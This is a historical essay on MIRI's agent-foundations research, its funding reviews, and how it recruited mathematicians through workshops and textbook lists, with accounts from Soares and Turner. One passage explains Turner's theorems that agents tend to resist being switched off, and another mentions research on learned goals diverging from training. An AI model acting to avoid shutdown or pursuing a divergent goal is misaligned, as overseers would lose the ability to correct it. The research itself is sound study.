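In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016. All five were on agent foundations, and MIRI had chosen them as some of its best. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) counts 12 anonymous reviewers, four of them Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside experts.

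According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the technical advisers thought that agent foundations had limited potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research. The consensus was also that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI roughly as important as the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early and its research might improve.

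The condition about deep learning left open the possibility that the mathematics would help if AI came later or by another method, which Soares's estimate of about 50 years made quite likely. Two people could therefore agree about the quality of MIRI's theorems but disagree about their value because they had different expectations about when and how powerful AI would arrive.

The reviews also covered only part of MIRI's work. MIRI (2016) had announced in May that half its team would study how to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In September, MIRI (2016) reported the grant and said the money would support both research agendas. MIRI's side also complained that Open Philanthropy's review had left out the one paper MIRI had written for academic readers.

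In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent designs", the part of MIRI's agenda that includes decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in successors. Dewey doubted that this work would apply to the advanced AI that people built, and he noted that few AI researchers supported it. He had more hope for AI that learns from humans how to reason. Open Philanthropy nevertheless renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, while restating its doubts about MIRI's approach and about how to judge the quality of MIRI's papers.

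### How the premises have fared

MIRI correctly expected powerful AI to come from new software before anyone copied a human brain. Yudkowsky's account of how researchers treat algorithms they can't interpret has also held up well, since companies now sell opaque neural networks.

Yudkowsky was wrong about which methods would win. In the 2013 conversation he said that neural networks were still around but had "lost", and Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then said that the field had moved on to systems with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. The much larger networks that followed were harder to interpret, so both men were too optimistic on this point.

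*MIRI's Approach* says that people who cannot write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably aren't ready to design a practical version. Later evidence counts against this as a claim about capability. Programmers did not have to solve the problem of how to find diamonds in a model of the world to build language models that can discuss diamonds, carbon atoms and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky had also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. He doubted that it would learn, just from watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.*, that the player wanted to survive. Today's models can explain what the player wants, but they learned about games from human writing, which is much easier than the task he had in mind.

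The claim about safety is harder to judge. A language model may describe human goals accurately without pursuing them, as Yudkowsky said of the AI that wanted smiles. Good behaviour in tests does not establish how a much more capable system would act, and MIRI still argues that there are "deep technical obstacles" to aiming smarter-than-human AI. People can now accept that argument without believing that theorems about ideal agents are the way to overcome those obstacles.

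MIRI's boldest promise, that its mathematics would be useful whatever form AI took, has the least support so far. The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues shows that research on trust in successors continued beyond its original form in logic, but the work is still theoretical, and engineers do not yet use it to check trained networks. Deep learning did become the leading method, and the 20 years in the reviewers' condition run until 2036.

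## Whom MIRI sought and whom the route brought in

MIRI's leaders thought safe AI needed new mathematics, so they looked for people who could invent it. They began looking before Helm or Soares had written a reading list. In June 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser wrote two LessWrong posts describing the recruits he wanted.

### The search for young mathematicians

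In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser gave three reasons for recruiting young mathematicians and computer scientists. They were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, they were not yet tied to a career, and he thought they were better at inventing mathematics because mental ability declines with age. Readers argued about the last reason. One quoted a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked around age 30, then remembered once citing studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was still open to older people.

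Muehlhauser thought the Harry Potter novel was one of the institute's best recruiting tools, because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. The institute planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments. It was also preparing SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for secondary-school students who were exceptionally good at mathematics, which would cost about $30,000. With more money, he wanted to sponsor the International Mathematical Olympiad and a programming contest for schools. He also wanted to publish a list of open problems interesting enough to attract people who did not think AI was dangerous.

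People who came only for the problems would be mathematically minded but might have no earlier opinion about what safe AI required. A selection effect would explain such recruits better than a common cause would.

The other post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), describes the people who might one day build a Friendly AI. They would need mathematical ability "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" (the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad). They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risks of AI. Muehlhauser suspected that almost nobody on Earth met all these conditions, so the institute would have to create such people. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest quality to change, which led him to this plan:

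1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Teach them about AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

Under this plan, the recruiters would select people for their mathematical ability and then teach them the institute's view of AI. If it worked, the institute would end up with mathematicians who agreed with it, even if no reading list had deterred people who disliked proofs.

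Readers questioned the emphasis on mathematics. One asked why the team would have only one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and who would catch his mistakes. A science olympiad medallist pointed out that many able people never enter such contests. Muehlhauser replied that he had written "level", and that a medal was only one sign of someone's level. Another reader worried that if the institute asked people who had done well in a contest to write in, many would attribute their results to luck and stay silent. He thought the institute should ask to hear from everyone interested and judge their ability itself.

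Somebody also asked whether the interest in olympiads came from Paul Christiano, a silver medallist and research associate of the institute. The reply was "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul."

Muehlhauser was less certain than his posts suggest. When a reader asked whether "raw math talent" was the best sign that someone could turn a vague problem into a precise one, a skill the reader associated more with programming, he said he was not sure, and that the requirement was mainly for the team that might eventually build the AI. The same reader found a short list of readings that the institute already recommended less intimidating than expected. An ordinary graduate student in mathematics could have managed the list, so the recruiters were asking for much more ability than their reading required.

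By October 2013, MIRI also valued its mathematical problems for the people they attracted. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Open Philanthropy's transcript of a meeting between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three sceptics, Muehlhauser argued that technical research attracted "higher-g thinkers" (*g* is psychologists' term for general intelligence) more easily than strategy research did. He wanted these people to think about strategy too, and was inviting some workshop participants to join a reading group on a draft of *Superintelligence*.

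Steinhardt called this oversimplified. He said that people have different skills and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work. MIRI had been interested in his own skills, since MIRI (2013) had listed him among the people it expected at a workshop that April.

### What each step rewarded

In November 2014, Soares described perhaps the shortest path to a research job at MIRI. Newcomers would study the textbooks and papers, go to a local MIRIx group a few times, and then attend a MIRI workshop or two and show that they could contribute to new research. He said the same path would also help people who wanted to work on these topics elsewhere.

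Learning from the textbooks suited people who could study proofs alone and had the time to do it. Nobody set exams or deadlines, although Soares offered guidance to anyone who told him they were starting. Helm had been even more welcoming to people who already knew the mathematics. In his 2013 course list, he told students that they might not feel special in a top mathematics programme, but that MIRI rarely heard from anyone who knew most of the subjects on the list. He told those who did, "you are special and we want to talk to you."

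At least two readers took him up on this. One already knew most of the mathematics and asked whether to get in touch at once or study the rest first. The other, who preferred the purer subjects, asked about summer internships and was told to send an email. The list had helped MIRI find two people who were already mathematical, and the first said that it had made a career in Friendly AI seem considerably more attractive.

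MIRIx groups suited people who lived near one and could discuss unsolved problems with others. A notice on Meetup, a site for organising local gatherings, quotes MIRI's invitation to "mathematicians, computer scientists, and formal philosophers" to run their own workshops. Some of these workshops had little to do with the textbooks. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford held one to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. Bostrom, Christiano and the philosopher Toby Ord attended, and the group came up with strategic considerations and ideas for technical research.

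MIRI's own workshops rewarded people who could produce new results quickly. In July 2013, eight participants spent a week on problems that included how a reasoner could learn mathematical truths from examples. Some statements, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", are true if every number passes a certain test. A single failure would refute such a statement, so a reasoner might come to believe it after seeing enough successes. Harder statements, such as "however far you count, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2", are true if every number has another number related to it in some way. No single case can refute these, because the next pair might always be further on. The group proved that a reasoner designed to become certain of every true statement of the simpler kind can end up assigning probability zero to true statements of the harder kind.

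Someone who had worked through Soares's logic textbooks could have followed this, but an engineer who was good at training neural networks would have had little to contribute that week. Yudkowsky told the sceptics in October that MIRI was trying to gather people "who do research work", rather than people who would influence others. In 2013, the research at its workshops was the kind done that week.

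### The workshops in numbers

The first workshop took place in Berkeley from 11 to 17 November 2012. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the participants were Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Bárász was also one of eight donors who had put up $115,000 to match other donations to the institute, which was raising money to shift from movement-building to research.

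Most of the later figures come from MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list that runs from 2013 to 2018.

| Year | Workshops | Logic, probability or decision theory | Machine learning | Broader or mixed | People at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2013 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8–13 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2015 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9–11 |
| 2016 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8–20 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10–11 |
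| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The list omits the 2012 workshop, includes one from April 2016 twice, and repeats the July 2013 names for April 2013. For April 2013, the table uses MIRI's advance announcement, which named 12 people. The April 2017 entry repeats the November 2017 names, so the table omits attendance for April. The numbering of one series skips the eighth workshop, so MIRI may have held one more than the table shows. The summer fellows programmes of 2015 and 2016 are also missing.

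All 13 workshops before 2016 were on logic, probability or decision theory, so until then nobody could meet MIRI's researchers at one by being good at machine learning alone. The workshops from 2012 to 2014 lasted at least a week, and MIRI planned the one in April 2013 to last three weeks, with only the four original participants staying to the end. In 2015 MIRI switched to three-day introductory workshops, which were easier to attend because someone with a job could fit one around a weekend.

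In 2016 MIRI started inviting people for other skills. Four workshops that summer covered the transparency of AI systems, their robustness, how to specify preferences, and how agents deal with one another. Participants came from universities and from companies such as Google and IBM. Three more workshops that year were for researchers "with machine learning backgrounds". One topic was how to penalise an AI for unwanted side effects. Another was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people or machines aim for it.

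Eleven people attended the first machine-learning workshop, in August 2016. Eight were from outside MIRI, and five of those eight had attended earlier workshops on logic, logical uncertainty or decision theory. Victoria Krakovna of Harvard, for example, had been at a decision-theory workshop in June 2015. For these five, contact with MIRI's mathematics did not rule out working on machine-learning safety. But anyone who had concluded from the mathematics that such work was pointless would probably not have attended, and the attendance lists don't show how many such people there were.

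MIRI also used the word "alignment" broadly when it named its workshops. In November 2017 it held a "Workshop on Approaches in AI Alignment" to explore how its agent foundations agenda overlapped with the research of Christiano, then at OpenAI. The next workshop, in July 2018, brought together interns from MIRI and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. By then a student who wanted to do technical work on AI safety could start at another institution and attend the same workshop as MIRI's interns.

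### From workshop to staff

The list gives each participant's employer or university, so readers can trace some people from their first workshop to a job at MIRI. The table includes everyone who made that move, according to the records.

| Researcher | First workshop | Affiliation at the time | Listed as MIRI staff by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Vienna | May 2015 |
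| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | May 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | November 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | May 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | October 2016 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | November 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | November 2016 | UC Berkeley | November 2017 |

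The table has large gaps. It leaves out anyone who never came to a workshop and people who were already on the staff when they first appear in the list, such as Ryan Carey and Jessica Taylor. The dates also run late. Fallenstein and Soares, for example, joined MIRI in April 2014, a year before the list shows them as staff. Most importantly, MIRI's list does not include what anyone had studied, which can't be inferred from the name of a university, so the table cannot establish what share of MIRI's hires were trained as mathematicians.

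All eight came to a workshop on logic, probability or decision theory before MIRI hired them, and most waited a year or more, which supports Soares's account of the path to a job. But MIRI held no other kind of workshop until mid-2016, so this doesn't show that MIRI preferred them to people who came for machine learning.

The dates also limit how much the reading lists can explain. Five of the eight had been to a workshop before Soares published his guide. MIRI announced Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Critch as participants on 7 March 2013, a couple of months after Helm's course list appeared, which was too soon for anyone to have learned enough mathematics for a research workshop from its 27 books. Demski had already done the research on probability and logic that his first workshop discussed. At least these four could already do the mathematics when MIRI found them, and had not learned it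 from MIRI's lists. Soares, who worked through part of Helm's list before he was hired, is the clearest exception.

The essays could still have brought some of them in, because LessWrong was four years old by then. The September 2013 workshop on decision theory included several people whose work was well known to LessWrong readers. Vladimir Slepnev came from Google. Wei Dai, who developed one of the theories in Soares's guide, and Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* was on both Nesov's and Helm's lists, had no institution beside their names. Few academic workshops would have invited people because of their blog posts, so in this respect the route was more open than a university department.

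Most workshop participants did not end up working for MIRI. The six introductory workshops of 2015 had 40 outside participants, and only three of them (Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski) later appear on the list as staff. The 40 came from many kinds of institution, including Ericsson, the Israel Defense Forces and a centre for theoretical physics. MIRI has not published who applied and was turned down, so it is impossible to tell whether the participants were more mathematical than the applicants as a whole.

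The same difficulty arises with the fellows programmes. In 2015 MIRI said it wanted computer scientists as well as mathematicians, but that does not show whom it accepted or what they did next.

### Books for olympiad winners

Muehlhauser's idea of reaching mathematicians through Harry Potter came back in 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the novel to winners at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad.

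The fund never paid for the books, although people often call this a grant from the fund. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), a private donor offered the money before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, had reached a decision. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) includes the books in a total of $923,150. The final total was $875,150, which excludes the books and another recommendation that the centre had not approved.

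Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said there was no evidence that the grant was the best way to interest olympiad winners in the long-term future. One thought it felt right to its supporters but lacked careful analysis. A defender replied that recruiting the winners into the effective altruism community should not be the aim. He said they would get the whole novel rather than a first volume because a full set would feel like a real prize and they could lend it to friends.

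The recommendation shows that funders still thought mathematical contests were a good place to look for talented people, years after MIRI had begun to recruit in other ways. It isn't evidence that the novel changed anyone's idea of alignment, because the winners had proved their ability before they received a copy and the book contains little about AI.

In spring 2019, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, also recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science. He praised Turner for reviewing many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asking others what to study. He was also glad that Turner had started on research problems long before he finished learning the mathematics usually described as the foundation of alignment. Habryka wanted many others to follow Turner's example, although he doubted that the resulting research would make much progress on the central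 problems. Reviewing textbooks in public could therefore still help someone get funding then, but the fund did not expect applicants to finish the list first.

### Whether the mathematics or the mathematicians came first

In November 2014, a reader of Soares's guide asked whether a book on moral philosophy should replace any of the titles. Someone answered that MIRI's work involved a lot of mathematics and that philosophy would probably be useless at this point. In the argument that followed, a sceptic compared MIRI to a company full of C# programmers, and a defender answered that MIRI had hired mathematicians because it needed them. The sceptic then asked what the mathematics was needed for, since MIRI kept producing papers about idealised systems that nobody could build.

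The early history mostly supports the defender. Around 2002, Yudkowsky wrote an appeal for programmers. LessWrong readers later recalled him warning in it that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and saying that the project would probably use Java. Several of them said the appeal had put them off offering any help. Yudkowsky told them that he now thought AI "is not a coding problem", and that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad would help an applicant get his attention. This exchange took place before the institute became MIRI and before it hired any of the researchers in the table above.

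In 2012 one critic complained that none of the institute's core members had any interesting achievements in mathematics. If he was right, the people who made this change were probably not mathematicians promoting their own subject. Soares does not seem to have been promoting his own subject either, since he came from Google and wrote a list with less programming in it than Helm's. Muehlhauser's 2012 posts justified the recruiting by saying that the work required new mathematics, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's move from outreach to mathematical research to the following year.

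The sceptic may have a better case for the years after that. A group made up largely of people who like logic will probably notice more problems that logic can solve, and find it easier to judge applicants who share its skills. MIRI's second research agenda, on machine learning, came after Taylor joined the staff and was largely her work, which would fit the idea that an institute's research follows the people it employs. But deep learning was advancing quickly at the time, which gave MIRI a reason to add the agenda whoever worked there.

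Muehlhauser's remark about "higher-g thinkers" suggests that both of them missed something. If MIRI chose some problems because they would attract brilliant people, its wish for certain recruits affected the research before those recruits arrived. Yudkowsky's preference for problems that were "crisp enough" for others to work on supports the same interpretation. The mathematics could then have reflected a sincere judgement about what safe AI required and also been a good way to attract mathematicians.

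Records of how MIRI chose its problems would help to separate these explanations. The defender is right about any problem that MIRI's leaders settled on before looking for someone to solve it, and the sceptic is right about any they adopted because a talented person they had hired wanted to work on it. Records of applications would be just as useful. If MIRI in 2014 regularly preferred logicians to equally able machine-learning researchers who were just as willing to work on its existing problems, even where the work did not need logic, it was choosing people like its own staff.

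Neither kind of record would show the reading list's effect, because an institute can recruit mathematicians by advertising for them, whether or not anyone reads Halmos on set theory. Finding that effect would require tracing the people who opened the first textbook and gave up, and they do not appear on any of MIRI's lists.

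## What people who took the route say it did to them

Several people who kept going with the textbooks wrote about them, mostly on LessWrong, while those who gave up had little reason to. Four of the accounts are detailed enough to compare. They come from Soares; Alex Turner, the doctoral student whose textbook reviews Habryka praised in 2019; the researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 and had read almost nothing on its list; and an early MIRI research associate, who joined before Helm published the course list.

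| | Training beforehand | What they read | What they then took the problem to be | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Computer science and economics; professional programmer | The Sequences, then seven textbooks | MIRI's problem, much as MIRI described it | Joined MIRI and wrote the guide |
| Turner | Computer science; little mathematics that he still remembered | The Harry Potter novel, the Sequences, then 15 books from 2018 onwards | Urgent, but he had no picture of the whole | Moved from theorems to experiments on trained networks |
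| MIRI researcher | Not stated | Almost none of the guide's books | Not stated, but wanted to know how minds work | Still at MIRI when explaining the list |
| Early associate | Not stated | Not stated | Came for the mathematics of decisions | Still enjoys it, but sees little link to today's AI |

### Soares before the textbooks

Soares had shown mathematical talent long before he heard of MIRI. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, a January 2014 post, he recalls being two years ahead of his classmates in mathematics and winning some regional competitions. He decided against studying the subject because he wanted to save the world, and thought this would take charisma, an understanding of the world economy and a reliable income. So he took degrees in computer science and economics and became a programmer at Google. In his spare time he learned Haskell, a programming language with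 close ties to logic, and read a little about type theory and category theory, but he had never formally studied mathematical logic.

*On saving the world*, the last post in the same series, describes the years he spent trying to design a better system of government. He also built a website to teach people to think more clearly, and while researching it he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he had. Eventually he read the rest of the Sequences and decided that AI was a more urgent problem than reforming government. He compares the realisation to having "ten years worth of wind knocked out of me".

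Until then, he had vaguely supposed that an AI would find its way to good values. He gave up that idea easily because he was already a moral relativist, but he was slower to accept the rest. Since Yudkowsky had introduced him to the subject, he expected to be biased towards Yudkowsky's view, and he spent months rethinking the question from the beginning. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

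Soares started on the textbooks on 11 August. If we look only at the course list, his conviction came before the reading and led both to it and to his joining the field. But the longer route includes the Sequences, and those essays changed his mind about which problem deserved the ability he already had. He doesn't say that they changed his opinion of machine-learning research, or that he had one.

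### Eighteen weeks of study

Between August and December 2013, Soares finished five textbooks and got halfway through two more. None of the seven was on machine learning, although Helm's list included textbooks on it. Two covered psychology and cognitive science, which he later judged not particularly relevant to MIRI's research. The other five were on category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and provability logic.

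He estimates that this took slightly less than 500 hours, on top of a full-time job. In a normal week he studied for 30 to 40 hours, including most of his evenings and much of the weekend. In November he cut this to 5 to 15 hours because he was also writing a novel.

Soares found *Model Theory* the hardest book. Its subject is which mathematical structures make a given set of sentences true. In *On learning difficult things*, written about ten weeks into his studies, he says it was the first time a textbook chapter had made no sense to him at all. He had to read each chapter three times. On the first reading he could check every step of a proof without seeing what was going on. On the second he understood what the theorems meant, but he didn't see why anyone would want to prove them until the third.

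He used only 30–50% of the time he had set aside for this book, compared with perhaps 80% normally. He guessed that the cause was slow progress or mental exhaustion. Because he studied alone, he also lost hours to small mistakes, such as misreading a symbol, that someone looking over his shoulder could have corrected in seconds. His main advice was to study with a friend, even one who knows no more mathematics, though he had not found a study partner himself.

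Soares's account suggests that the route selected for free time and stamina as well as mathematical ability. He lived with two close friends who kept him company on days when he barely left his room. He lost a little weight, ground his teeth in his sleep and let his performance at work slip from "exemplary" to "good". Someone equally good at logic but with young children or a less secure job could have found this pace impossible.

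MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of its December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein discover a formal system they called Fallenstein's Monster. It avoided a flaw in one of the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based AI has in trusting its successor. Soares became a research associate within weeks and a full-time researcher about a month after that. By November 2014 he was calling the Monster "hackish" in his guide and recommending a more elegant solution.

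### How one programmer's path became a guide

In the January post, Soares advised people with a background like his to start with *Naive Set Theory*, then read *Computability and Logic* and the first two chapters of *Model Theory*. His guide ten months later began with the same two textbooks and also assigned those chapters of *Model Theory*, but it was for anyone who wanted to work on MIRI's problems, whatever their background.

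This may help explain some of his choices. He already knew algorithms and functional programming when he started on Helm's list, and he left both subjects off his own. A mathematician who followed the guide might have needed them more than he had. He kept set theory at the front even though, in his 2013 *Book Review* of Halmos, he had been unsure how useful it was for modern AI research. His "wild guess" then was that logic, model theory and provability were more important. He therefore expected logic to matter when he had barely begun to study it, which again suggests that he had picked up MIRI's views before he read the textbooks.

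The alignment researcher John Wentworth later wrote his own study plan, *Study Guide*. In it, he observes that researchers recommend very different ways into the field, and that they usually recommend the path they took themselves. He includes his own guide in this, which is for people who want to do fairly theoretical work like his, using mathematics from many areas.

Soares seems to have defined alignment more broadly than his choice of books suggests. When he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, he described some of MIRI's critics as people who thought alignment was a pressing concern but doubted that better theory was what was missing. He disagreed with them about what to do but didn't deny that they cared about the same problem.

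### Turner's journey through the guide

Alex Turner came to the subject through fiction. He recalls not reading regularly before he found *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He thinks the novel may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which look opaque at first, and he had a set specially printed for his younger brother. The novel did for Turner what Muehlhauser had hoped it would do for mathematics students, although Turner was studying computer science. He was in the second year of his doctorate when he decided, in early 2018, that he had to help solve alignment, and he says he did not remember much formal mathematics or computer science.

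He posted his textbook reviews on LessWrong as TurnTrout. In *Becoming Stronger*, he calls the series a journey through MIRI's research guide, though he strayed somewhat from it. At least five of the 15 books he reviewed are in the guide. He started with *Naive Set Theory*, as Soares had advised. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook came next, followed by linear algebra, statistics, analysis and an introduction to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. He didn't get to *Computability and Logic* until the eighth book, and he never reviewed *The Logic of Provability*.

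Turner therefore studied a lot of machine learning before much logic. The guide had changed since 2014, and Russell and Norvig's textbook was back on the list by the time he used it, so his experience can't show what happened to people who used the list when it had no AI textbook.

Turner's first review, *Set Up for Success*, gives an idea of what a computer scientist has to adjust to in *Naive Set Theory*. In set theory, a function is just a set of pairs. The function that doubles the numbers 1, 2 and 3 is {(1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6)}. A programmer expects a function to do something, such as look up an answer efficiently, and he warned readers not to waste an hour searching for a way to make a set of pairs do that.

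Turner spent three hours on the proof of Zorn's lemma, a result about collections in which some members come above others. If every chain of members, each above the last, is matched or topped by some member of the collection, then some member has nothing above it. He understood the statement but not the proof. He went to his classes, worked it out on the bus home, and wrote his own version because he thought the book's was poor. He finished the book in just over a week.

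One reader replied that most people should probably learn more mathematics, partly because it would help them reason about other things, and offered to write explanations on request. The argument would also apply to someone who never intended to work on AI.

Turner worried that he might study alone for months, then go to a MIRIx workshop and find that he had not been rigorous enough. He later thought he might have got twice as much from his studies if he had known a few things at the start, above all to use flashcard software that shows each fact again just before the user is likely to forget it.

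### What Turner thought of it four years later

In 2022 Turner finished his doctorate and published a long list of the mistakes he had made since 2018. One was trying to catch up with other thinkers. He wanted to be like Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shlegeris, who knew about many subjects, and he studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt obliged to know as much as they did. A list of prerequisites gave him an obvious next step, and he says he would have felt "adrift" without one.

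Turner made a similar mistake in his research. In the summer of 2019 his friend Daniel Filan suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He kept working on problems with clear boundaries because it felt good to prove new theorems. By 2022 he thought he should have attempted the complete picture long before he felt ready.

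Some of these theorems were about power. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Three-quarters of the ways its goal could rank the four outcomes put one of those three first, which gives the agent a reason to stay on. Turner proved results of this kind for much more general cases. He had felt since 2019 that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with different goals would seek similar means, ought to be provable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave two of his papers prominent places in its programme.

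In the retrospective Turner was still proud of these papers. By 2024 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had misdirected thousands of hours towards proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces a system that tries to maximise its reward, the score it receives in training. He had come to think that rewards shape how a system behaves in particular situations and do not become its goal. If so, a theorem about agents that perfectly maximise a reward might reveal little about trained networks.

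Turner blames the wasted effort on mistaken ideas about reward, and accuses Bostrom of a related confusion in a foundational text on alignment. He doesn't blame the textbooks on set theory and logic. If he is right, the books with little mathematics misdirected his research more than the ones with a lot. The idea that misled him was about machine learning, so he had not dismissed that subject.

In early 2022 Turner met Quintin Pope, who asked how people come to have their values and what this might imply for trained AI. Turner moved towards experiments. He and his students examined a neural network trained to solve mazes and found they could push it towards the top right corner by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity. He later joined Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team.

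Turner gives the best first-hand evidence of a teaching effect, although the effect differs from the one in the second claim. The list gave him a respectable way to prepare, and he prepared for too long. He made clear progress by proving theorems, which let him put off asking whether they would help. He is still proud of having learned a lot of mathematics. He also warns against saying "I'm just not a math person", which he thinks is a story people tell about themselves and then live by. If he is right, some people may have left the route because of how they saw themselves, before they knew whether they could do the work.

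### Researchers who stayed with theory

Somebody once asked whether MIRI's old reading list was still enough for its newer research. A researcher who had joined in 2015 answered with a summary of the thinking behind it:

1. Anyone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of something, built up from its parts, should probably start with mathematics.
2. In a field without settled methods, it is best to study broadly and concentrate on foundations.
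3. Someone who wants to understand minds should pay a little more attention to three areas: how to form beliefs (logic, probability), how to pursue goals (machine learning, game theory) and algorithms.
4. The list is MIRI's best guess at the best textbook on each subject.

The researcher endorsed the first three points only for people who already wanted that kind of understanding, and had little to say about the fourth. The test was whether someone would still want to understand minds if MIRI announced the next day that it was switching to work on global poverty.

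This advice is for people who have already selected themselves. It includes machine learning among the subjects to study, but as a branch of mathematics that explains how minds can work. The summary contains no suggestion that anyone should run experiments. The researcher's reasoning also justifies studying much more than the list covered, since it leads to the conclusion "learn all fields of math".

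Another researcher answered the same question with a reading list for a different theoretical programme. It covered computational complexity, probability, machine learning theory and "bandits", which are problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, but it included no textbook on set theory or provability. This researcher's work on learning was as mathematical as anything in Soares's guide.

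Studying broadly also has drawbacks. A LessWrong essay on preparing for poorly understood problems recommends breadth, but warns that some subjects, including much advanced mathematics, seem widely applicable and are rarely useful in practice. The essay advises readers to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try every new tool on one of them. For a similar purpose, Soares's guide told readers to alternate between the basics and a research topic. Turner mostly studied the basics first, a habit he later regretted.

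### An associate who came for the mathematics

The early associate's story is almost the reverse of the one in the second claim. In the comments under *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, this person recalls joining the Singularity Institute's research associates in the hope of doing the mathematics of decision theory. There was less of that mathematics than the associate had expected, and for what seemed like months, several emails a day arrived about saving the world. The associate also had a job at Google, could not keep up, and left the programme later that year.

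The associate also mentions being credited with the main result in the paper on FairBot, which points to Vladimir Slepnev, who worked at Google.

Muehlhauser wanted to publish problems that would attract people whether or not they worried about AI, and the associate had come largely for the problems. The associate liked mathematics but never came to believe that MIRI's mathematics was the real work on alignment. In the comment, the associate calls agent foundations an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to aligning the AI that companies are now developing. The associate leaves it to others to decide whether the field deserves money or prestige.

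This is good evidence that the mathematics could draw someone in without narrowing their idea of alignment. But it is only one case, and the associate was unusual in helping to invent the subject that later newcomers learned from textbooks.

### Readers who took only part of the route

Others used the guide more casually. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* recommends reading most of the alignment articles on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. The writer then used Soares's guide and Wentworth's as catalogues of mathematics, picking whatever sounded interesting. As an example of alignment research, the post suggests *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about how machine learning could produce a system with a goal that differs from the one it was trained on.

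The guide introduced at least one reader to machine learning. An experienced software developer with an engineering degree, who had never paid the subject much attention, took Andrew Ng's online course because the guide recommended it, then wrote a long post about how the eleven weeks had changed their understanding. The 2014 version of the guide did not recommend the course.

David Udell published *Math Upskilling Notes* on 26 May 2022, just before MIRI added its note sending newcomers elsewhere. It collects his notes on *Naive Set Theory*, a linear algebra textbook and Jaynes's book on probability. He drew on the old guide, a plan by Wentworth and a LessWrong list of the best textbooks on every subject. People were still using the list to find good textbooks after it had stopped being the way to a job.

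### How far to trust the accounts

These stories are not independent. Soares wrote his partly to inspire others to follow him. Turner had read Soares's posts about self-study before starting his own, and Udell names both men as inspirations. Each writer knew that such a story was supposed to start modestly, continue through many textbooks and, with luck, end in a contribution to research.

These accounts are also mostly success stories. Soares published his after MIRI had offered him a position, and he might well not have published it if he had studied for 500 hours and then been no use at the workshop. None of these writers gave up because of the mathematics. The programmer who argued with Soares in 2014 thought MIRI's theory was useless for building AI but did not complain that it was too hard, and the early associate wanted more mathematics than the institute had to offer. The accounts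 are therefore consistent with a selection effect but can't be used to measure it. Most of the writers liked mathematics or were willing to learn a lot of it, but people who disliked it would be missing from this sample even if they had made up most of the readers.

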